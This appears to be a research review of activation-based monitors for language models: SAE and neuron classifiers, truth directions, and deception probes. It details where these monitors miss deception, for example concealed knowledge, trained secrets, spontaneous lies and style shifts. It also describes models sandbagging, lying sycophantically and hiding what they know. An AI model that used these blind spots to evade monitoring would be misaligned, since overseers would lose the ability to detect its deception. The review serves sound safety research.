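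In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder latents with five standard methods applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

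Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a developer gets better results with SAE classifiers among the options than without them. Their simulated developer tries every available method and keeps the one that scores highest on separate validation data. This avoids comparing the best SAE classifier with the best alternative on the test data, which would favor whichever side had more attempts. When data was plentiful and balanced, the developer chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE classifiers brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Validation scores are unreliable when the training data contains wrong labels, so for that case the team compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression and again saw no advantage.

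In eight further tests on texts that differed from the training texts, for example in language, the SAE classifiers often generalised worse than logistic regression. The classifier for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the test texts by 0.024, so some of the weakness came from unrelated latents. This is a milder test than a new subcase, however, because a translated sentence is the same case in a new form.

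Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a task much closer to a monitor's, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also rewrote some harmful-looking requests to make them innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used jailbreaks and rewrites that were not in the training data.

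A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single latent could separate even the training examples. A classifier using about 20 latents could, and did well on similar test data, but was distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that the dictionary had been trained on too few conversations, and training it further on chat data closed about half the gap.

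Absorption could explain the failure of single latents if it had left gaps in a latent for harmful intent. But Smith and colleagues point out that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case no single latent would represent it and the probe succeeds by combining many concepts. The choice of latents was also not the whole problem. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, to which every active latent contributes, and it was still significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than the probe on the original activations, because the SAE had discarded information that the monitor needed.

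Dictionaries with better reconstruction, such as Tree SAEs, might lose less information. Both teams used standard dictionaries, so their results do not rule this out. But in a follow-up, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels caution that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how well an SAE does on tasks people care about.

The latents did help with debugging. Smith and colleagues used them to discover that the harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before the comparison. This may have made the linear probe look better, because it could otherwise have relied on those differences. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in datasets without using an SAE.

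Anthropic reported a more favourable result in its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024. Classifiers for text about bioweapons did better with latents than with raw activations in a few scenarios, but the researchers still called raw activations a strong baseline and possibly the better choice when performance matters most. Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after its own results. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from work on decomposing models completely to research with more immediate safety uses, including activation monitors.

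### Neurons as detectors

An alternative is to use the model's own neurons, which are grouped in a block called the MLP in each layer. A neuron computes a single number from the incoming activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the activation. It therefore resembles an SAE latent, and its fixed vector corresponds to the latent's decoder vector. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

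Several teams have recently questioned that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the Gospels. The Gospel in question is John's, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

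In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Goodfire had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model could use a description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easier task than monitoring for fraud, which also requires distinguishing fraud from honest writing about money. The descriptions were also less precise for weak activations than for strong ones, and an unusual subcase might activate a neuron only weakly.

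The team found that the model could do without most of its neurons on any given token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models. In each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 per token and the largest about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model needs to predict the next token, so they don't show that detecting one concept takes thousands of neurons. But they make it less likely that a large model handles a broad concept like deception with only one neuron.

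In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text in open models. They selected the neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, neither of which needed labelled examples. The selection used the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, a tool for interpreting the vector that a neuron adds. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

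That makes neurons most attractive when a developer has no examples yet. If they are worried about a new kind of scam, they could look for a suitable neuron straight away instead of collecting data for a probe. But although the neurons beat keyword search on harmful text as a whole, they may still miss some categories of harm.

The model's neurons are trained without the sparsity penalty that causes absorption in SAEs, but a neuron for a general concept can still miss a subcase if other neurons handle it. The selection method would not reveal this, because neither the passages that activate a neuron most nor the vector it adds shows which harmful texts fail to activate it. To find those texts, a developer needs labelled examples from each category.

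## Is there one internal direction for falsehood, or many?

Language models seem to have many internal directions for falsehood. Some separate true from false statements on a wide range of subjects, while others work for only one kind of falsehood. A linear probe trained on ordinary false statements usually detects other ordinary false statements, but it can miss a wrong answer that a model gives because the user suggested it.

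Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models have one internal direction for falsehood or many. Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, and *Truth is Universal* used a general truth direction to detect simple lies with 95% accuracy and more realistic ones with 82%. But Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes that were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts were 37% to 41% accurate on negated facts. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) attributed uneven transfer to many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found good transfer between trivia datasets but little between trivia, biology and arithmetic. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and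 found that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred.

In February 2026, Ying and colleagues argued that both sides could be right. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, others that work in several, and others that work in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of them.

### Five types of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

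To test the hypothesis, Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five types:

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling a wrong action "not wrong" |

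Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four types, with about 600 true and 600 false statements in each, and the team removed poor ones by hand. Some false versions add "not", some change a number and some substitute a wrong name, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

The sycophantic-lying set uses multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. The team first asked the model each question without any context. They then asked it again, this time with a message from a user who claimed expertise, for example as a physics professor at Stanford, and suggested an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the team counted the case as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert suggested the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone can't distinguish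 them.

In the expectation-inverted set, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user has asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The probes used logistic regression on activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five types also transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and inverted lying, barely better than guessing.

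On the inverted set, where the labels are reversed, a probe that responded only to false statements would score near 0, and one that responded only to departures from the user's request would score near 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that the probes respond to some of both, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. A probe trained on inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, so it seems to respond more to literally true statements than to false ones.

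### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, including three existing tests, one each for insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in a role. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. So at least one direction works for all the domains, even though the probes trained on ordinary statements had failed on sycophantic and inverted lying.

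As in the earlier model, each separate probe uses a blend of shared and specific directions. If a probe transfers poorly, its blend doesn't suit the new domain, but a better-chosen direction might.

Jayabahu (2026) demonstrated this with a simple game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the answer the game calls for is always the same as the true bit, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either. The two are always opposite with a rival. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B by reward until it lied to rivals every time. On those lies, a probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true bit, so the model's activations still encoded it. The probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own might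 suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth.

The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The experiment still shows that information about the truth had not disappeared.

### Comparing directions by the scores they produce

Much of the evidence for separate notions of truth comes from the angles between probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared separate directions for correct answers to questions about science, biology and common misconceptions. In five models, no cosine similarity exceeded 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. But two nearly orthogonal probes can still rank texts similarly, because their weights may differ mainly in directions along which the activations hardly vary.

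Ying and colleagues therefore used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this variation into account:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. For example, if a = (1, 5, 0) and b = (1, 0, 5), their plain cosine is 1/26, or about 0.04. If the activation coordinates are uncorrelated, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along each of the others, the Mahalanobis cosine is 100/125, or 0.80.

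For each pair of domains, the team used the second domain's covariance to measure the similarity between a probe trained on the first domain and a probe trained on the second. A linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in the first probe's AUROC on the second domain (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

In a follow-up, Ying and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller models, in other layers and in tasks unrelated to truth. R² was at least 0.93 throughout, while the plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06. They also derived the relationship. Let d again be the number of standard deviations between the average scores of true and false cases. If the classes are balanced and the second probe separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately

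d / √(4 + d²)

and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), as before. A d of 1 gives a cosine of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.76, and a d of 2 gives 0.71 and 0.92. Both formulas flatten out at high values of d, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

The derivation also makes the 0.98 less surprising. If the second probe is nearly perfect, its scores almost reproduce the labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine measures how well the first probe's scores correlate with the labels. AUROC measures nearly the same thing. The fit was weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79. The formula also requires labelled examples from the new domain, so it can't be used to predict misses in a domain without labels, and a developer who has labels can test the old probe directly. Its main contribution to the dispute is to show that a small plain cosine is poor evidence for separate notions of truth.

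### Erasing directions

Successful joint training shows that a general direction exists, but it doesn't show whether specific directions exist alongside it. Ying and colleagues looked for specific directions by removing directions from the activations and examining what was left.

The first experiment began with a probe trained on all the domains. Its direction v, scaled to length 1, was then subtracted from every activation x:

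x′ = x − (x·v)v

Every activation is now zero along v, so a new probe has to use a different direction. The team found five mutually orthogonal directions that worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. If the model had only one truth direction, the second probe would have done no better than chance.

After removing these five directions, they repeated the procedure on groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements, to remove directions that only some domains share. The paper's text and figures give different numbers for how many directions they removed at each of these later steps. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others, as one would expect of domain-specific directions.

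Some of these specific directions may reflect how the examples were written rather than how the model represents truth. For instance, Gemini could have phrased its false logical statements in a characteristic way, and a probe that detected that phrasing would also work in only one domain.

The second experiment looked for truth directions shared by only some domains. It used LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. The team erased the truth label for one domain, such as logical statements, and retrained the probes for the other domains. These probes remained accurate on their own domains, so they didn't depend on what had been erased. But when tested on the other remaining domains, a probe might still work on some and fail on others it had handled before. The erased directions must therefore have been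 shared by some domains and not others.

Ying and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of shared and specific directions that could reproduce all the results. The best fit put most of the weight on directions shared by three to six domains. This is weaker evidence than the erasures, because the fitting method penalises the total number of directions and so favours one direction shared by four domains over four specific ones.

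### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues tested probes for ordinary truth on sycophantic lying in the base and chat versions of several models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. If scores are normally distributed, the drop for the 70B model reduces recall at a 1% false-positive rate from about 8% to 3%, so a monitor would be nearly useless in either version.

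They suggest this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test whether it causes the sycophancy. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

The sycophantic cases may also not all be lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that labelling answers as sycophantic because they changed also catches random changes. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only confident answers, and got similar results when they kept only cases in which the original answer was correct. Neither filter rules out that the supposed expert persuaded the model. If the model represents its new answer as true, a probe for falsehood should not flag it.

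Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that sycophancy and other falsehoods are not so separate. Pandey studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. In twelve open models, 40% to 87% of the heads that responded most to a user's wrong answer were also among those that responded most to false statements. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy almost unchanged. Probes trained on the sycophancy prompts detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

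Pandey's probes use activations from before the model replies to compare users who are wrong with users who are right, so they would fire even if the model went on to correct the user. Ying and colleagues read the reply itself, after the model has changed its answer. A model could represent the user's mistake much like any other false statement but represent its own agreement differently. Pandey instead attributes the discrepancy to method, arguing that difference-of-means directions isolate what the two tasks share. But the paper's appendix describes the transfer-test probes as logistic regression.

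Ying and colleagues also tested whether truth directions affect a model's answers by pushing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along each direction while it compared correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and using factual questions favours the specific directions, because most of them came from factual statements. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. A direction that steers poorly can still be useful for monitoring, since a monitor only reads activations along it and doesn't change them.

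### Can a true statement be a lie?

Lying usually means stating something one believes to be false. A model that makes a true statement when asked for false ones has disobeyed but hasn't lied, though it may still have deceived someone who expected a false one. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, so deception and lying need separate labels. The inverted set tests whether a probe follows the user's expectations, so a probe that fails it may still detect lies in the usual sense.

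von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use nearly the opposite labels. For them, a model lies whenever it contradicts what it would consistently say as an ordinary assistant, even if it is playing a flat-earther at the user's request. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. A falsehood told on request is therefore a lie for von Klinski and colleagues and the honest case for Ying and colleagues.

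Both teams trained accurate linear probes for their own labels on Llama 3.3 70B, using training data that included ordinary true and false statements. So high accuracy doesn't establish that a direction represents falsehood. The joint probe may partly detect departures from the user's request, such as a false statement when the user asks for a fact or a true one when the user asks for dishonesty. This can't explain the probe's success on sycophantic lying, though, where the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest cases.

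There is direct evidence that truth probes often confuse falsehood with disobedience. Von Klinski and colleagues wrote questions with a formatting instruction, such as putting the answer in square brackets, and paired a correct answer that broke the instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes in their results had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956, but it ranked answers the wrong way round on other tests. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had studied a similar problem in two smaller models. According to Ying and colleagues, its probes tracked the answer that the model's instructions called for instead of the truth.

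The fix was to add questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, and to label each answer by whether it was true. A new probe trained with these questions included scored 1.000 on the formatting test. For a monitor meant to keep false information from users, these labels are better than those in the inverted set, where a falsehood told on request is labeled honest.

### A kind of lie that nobody listed

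Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on new examples from domains in its training data. A developer can't tell from the probe's success how it would perform in a domain that nobody had thought to include.

In the earlier model with no shared direction, a probe did well on the subcases in its training data but could only guess on a new one. Joint training on ten domains could likewise succeed without a shared truth direction. If the domains' truth directions were unrelated but equally strong, a probe that added them up would have its d divided by √10 in each domain, because the other nine directions would contribute only noise. The follow-up on Mahalanobis cosines estimated that the best direction for each dataset had a d above 20. Dividing 20 by √10 gives 6.3, for an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Even if the estimates were twice the true values, the AUROC would be 0.99.

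This can't explain the good transfer among the five ordinary types, so those types must share something. Sycophantic lying might share little with them. Ying and colleagues suggest that probes may find general directions by combining specific ones.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* tested new domains directly by training probes on six tasks and applying them to a seventh. These probes did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh task. No weighted combination of six single-task probes matched the probes trained on the seventh task either. Training on all seven tasks together worked about as well as adding up seven separate probes, much as in the calculation above. However, the probes in this paper predicted whether the model's own answers were correct. A model may not recognise its own mistakes, so those mistakes may be harder to detect than falsehoods that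 contradict what it would normally say.

Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors on half of their types of lie. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types but only 0.70 to 0.75 on the rest. Transfer was best between similar settings, such as two in which the model pretended to lack an ability. Adding more varied data didn't improve transfer, although Liu and colleagues had found that it helped truth probes on new types of task. The detectors were fine-tuned language models that answered whether they had lied, not linear probes, so these results aren't direct evidence about directions. They do show that poor transfer isn't limited to linear classifiers.

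Von Klinski and colleagues obtained the most encouraging result. They trained their new probe only on simple statements about cities, translations and chemical elements, plus the questions with instructions to answer wrongly. They then tested it on 15 personas with false beliefs, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. The true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, so the probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.33 to 0.90 for the earlier probes.

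Three narrow topics were enough here because the added questions separated truth from obedience, as the persona test does. Developers can add such questions only for a confusion they have already identified. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's tests for such confusions, but only 0.171 on the persona test.

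## Does a deception probe catch kinds of deception it was not trained on?

Deception probes catch some kinds of deception they were not trained on and miss others. They sometimes give lies lower deception scores than honest answers. Many of the worst failures involve a model hiding what it knows or can do.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

The usual starting point is a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a probe works. Each training example tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplies its reply, a simple statement about a topic such as blue whales. The reply is the same under both instructions, and the probe ignores its last five tokens, which usually determine whether the statement is true. The probe therefore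 has to learn how the instruction itself changes the activations.

The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on an evaluation (sandbagging), even though its training data contained neither trades nor evaluations.

It is less clear how much deception the probe catches at a fixed false-positive rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported 96% recall at a 1% false-positive rate on a role-playing test. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all harmless replies, instead of first averaging the scores within each reply. Pooling gives a 300-token reply a hundred times the weight of a three-token one, so it doesn't limit false alarms to 1% of replies. When they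 corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports another reproduction, with 86.7% recall and an AUROC of 0.963.

Both reproductions measured false positives on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, not on honest role-play. Natarajan and colleagues found that the same kind of probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. On a service popular with novelists, the false-positive rate would probably be well above 1%.

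### Sixteen kinds of deception

To test whether one probe is enough, Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 16 kinds of deception in a 1991 taxonomy. They used the same factual statements for every probe and changed only the instructions. For concealment, the deceptive instruction was to "conceal how you know things or omit relevant context". They tested the probes on ten datasets of replies from Google's Gemma 2 9B.

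The default probe, which used the original instructions, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721. Picking whichever of the 16 probes did best on each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. The gains were very uneven, as five of the datasets show:

| Dataset | What the model does | Default probe | Best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | Lies about facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
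| MASK, doubling down | Repeats such a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Underperforms on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing Game | Persuades a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The MASK benchmark tests whether models stay honest when they have an incentive to lie. The best probe for its known-facts dataset came from an instruction to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate, which fits what the benchmark tests. On sandbagging, the default probe performed close to chance, although the same method had scored above 0.96 on Llama 3.3 70B, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

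The mean of 0.797 is higher than an operator should expect, because choosing a probe after seeing the scores favours probes that scored well by chance. If 16 independent probes were all useless, their AUROCs would still scatter around 0.5. The highest AUROC would average about 0.57 on a dataset the size of MASK known facts (84 honest and 125 deceptive replies), and about 0.64 on one the size of the smallest of the ten datasets (27 of each).

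This effect is smaller for real probes because they resemble each other, and it can't explain a rise in AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But at 0.374, the default probe ranked honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not, so more than a third of the rise only brings the AUROC up to 0.5, which is chance level.

Natarajan and colleagues also chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the rankings are fairly stable. An operator would still need labelled examples to make this choice, and could get better results by training a probe on them. Probes trained directly on examples from a dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

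An operator without labels might still know which kind of deception to expect. To test whether this is enough, the team built a synthetic test set for each kind by instructing Gemma to commit it, using different wording from the training instructions. The matched probe beat the default probe for 12 of the 16 kinds. A fair coin would land heads at least that often only about 4% of the time. The matched probe was also among the top three probes for eight kinds, compared with three expected by chance. Because the probe was not chosen after seeing the results, this is moderately good evidence that matching helps.

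However, in both the training and test data, the model was following an instruction to deceive. A probe for concealment might still miss a model that conceals something without being told to.

The synthetic tests also show some transfer between kinds. Many of the probes scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, whichever kind they were trained on, so they probably share a signal of the intent to deceive. But the probes' scores don't group according to the taxonomy. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and forgery gave similar scores to the same texts, while the counterfeiting probe's scores were unlike those of any other probe. The instruction for forgery was to fabricate details or evidence, and the one for counterfeiting was to make up fake sources or evidence. These instructions are nearly the same, so a probe may depend on the wording of its instruction as much as on the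 kind of deception.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the factual statements. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content. But they varied the instructions much more than the other two factors. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers, and nearly all the training sets consisted of short factual statements. So the result doesn't mean that adding real examples of concealment would make little difference.

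In one example, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answers a question about what Boeing knew before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flags the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies does not. The default probe may have learned to react to true answers given in a role that calls for lying, much as some truth directions track what a prompt requires rather than what is true.

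### Lies about what the model knows

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a broader collection of lies by open models. According to Cooney and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that probes of the Goldowsky-Dill type had near-chance accuracy in many settings, as did a detector based on models' answers to unrelated follow-up questions.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on four Liars' Bench settings using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They added examples from DolusChat, a dataset of paired truthful and deceptive replies, to the benchmark's standard training data. In the main comparison, the added examples were all fabrications. The next table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the model. The last column covers probes trained on half of each setting's own examples,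 using activations from a follow-up question.

| What the model does | Trained on other lies | Trained on this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Convinces the user of something false about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

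In the last setting, the activations contain usable information, but the probe trained on other lies ranks the denials below honest answers. At the default threshold, it caught at most 1% of them. Liars' Bench reported an AUROC of 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in the same setting, so the problem occurs in more than one model. Reversing the probe's scores would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87, but an operator would need labelled denials to know that the scores needed reversing, and the reversed probe would fail on the first kind of lie.

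Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that the probe partly responds to confident detail, which fabrications add. It would then give low scores to denials, which sound more like refusals. Moustafa and colleagues think the gap between the synthetic training data and the test prompts probably contributed.

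Moustafa and colleagues also compared probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three. Omissions were the best training data for detecting denials of hazardous knowledge, at both depths. No type was best in every setting, and the mixture was best in none. This is consistent with the earlier toy model, where adding unrelated subcases to the training set lowers recall on a new subcase that resembles one already there. But the evidence is weak, because Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, and an automated check by Cooney and colleagues disagreed with 34% of the lie labels in a version of the wrong-answer setting.

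More varied instructions didn't help much in a larger test either. Cooney and colleagues asked 31 models to answer trivia questions, with prompts that gave them many motives for lying. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. The original Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median of 0.84. Retraining it on more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues gave 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others. The original probe tended to work better on more capable models.

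Cooney and colleagues then fine-tuned two Qwen models to hide something, such as knowing the user's gender or deliberately failing at maths. They checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models knew what they were denying. On these trained lies, the probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but at its chosen threshold it was barely better than chance at telling them apart.

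The fine-tuning might have changed how the models represent lies, or the probe might fail on secrets of this kind. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues gave the gender secret to an ordinary Qwen model in its prompt. The probe's balanced accuracy was still only 0.50, so it failed on this kind of lie even without the fine-tuning. A different probe reads the activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied. It reached 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of only 0.65 on the trained lies, so the fine-tuning does seem to be the problem for that probe.

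### Deception without an instruction

Most of this training data comes from models that were following instructions to deceive, but operators mainly worry about deception that nobody requested. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested whether a probe trained on either kind detects the other in Llama 3.1 70B. Every scenario contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

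A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. When trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception, the best AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. If the scores are normally distributed, these last two AUROCs correspond to recalls of about 36% and 73% at a 1% false-positive rate.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them generalises better. Instructed deception is also easier for any probe to detect, which explains part of the difference between the two directions of transfer. Transferred probes achieved 98% of the balanced accuracy of a probe trained on the tested setting in one direction, and 96% in the other.

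The average directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. But a classifier trained on instructed examples to identify the kind of deception correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it recognised 99.5% of honest replies. Some of the errors may be fabrications labelled as omissions, which a monitor would still flag as deception. The model also produced few spontaneous fabrications to test.

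Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found much worse transfer with a stricter comparison. They trained probes on DolusChat and measured how often a deceptive reply scored higher than a truthful reply from the same example, so differences between scenarios couldn't help the probes as they may have in Luikham's comparison. The deceptive reply scored higher nearly every time when the model was instructed to deceive, but when it deceived spontaneously, the probes performed at or near chance for both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

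The spontaneous sample was small, and some of its labels look doubtful. In one example, an AI system is supposed to be hiding that a refugee shelter received only 60% of its promised food. In the reply labelled as deceptive, the system boasts of meeting 82% of commitments but also admits that the last delivery was 40% short. The probe might be correct not to score that reply higher than the truthful one.

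Poor transfer can also make a monitor impractical by causing too many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on MASK and tested it on DolusChat. At a threshold that caught 99% of lies, it flagged roughly half of the honest replies. A probe trained on DolusChat could catch essentially all the lies while flagging about 10% of honest replies.

Monitors for AI agents face the same trade-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by tool-using agents under pressure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on the actions of agents based on Google's Gemini. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was limited to flagging 1%. The probe read the activations of a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, during a replay of Gemini's actions, so it may detect that a model is reading about deception rather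 than deceiving. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943, but most of the positive cases were falsification, so it could be missing much of the concealment.

### Style and surface features

Probes can fail even when the kind of deception stays the same and only the style of the text changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a workshop paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed when the style changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the mean AUROC back to about 0.98, even on styles not in the training data.

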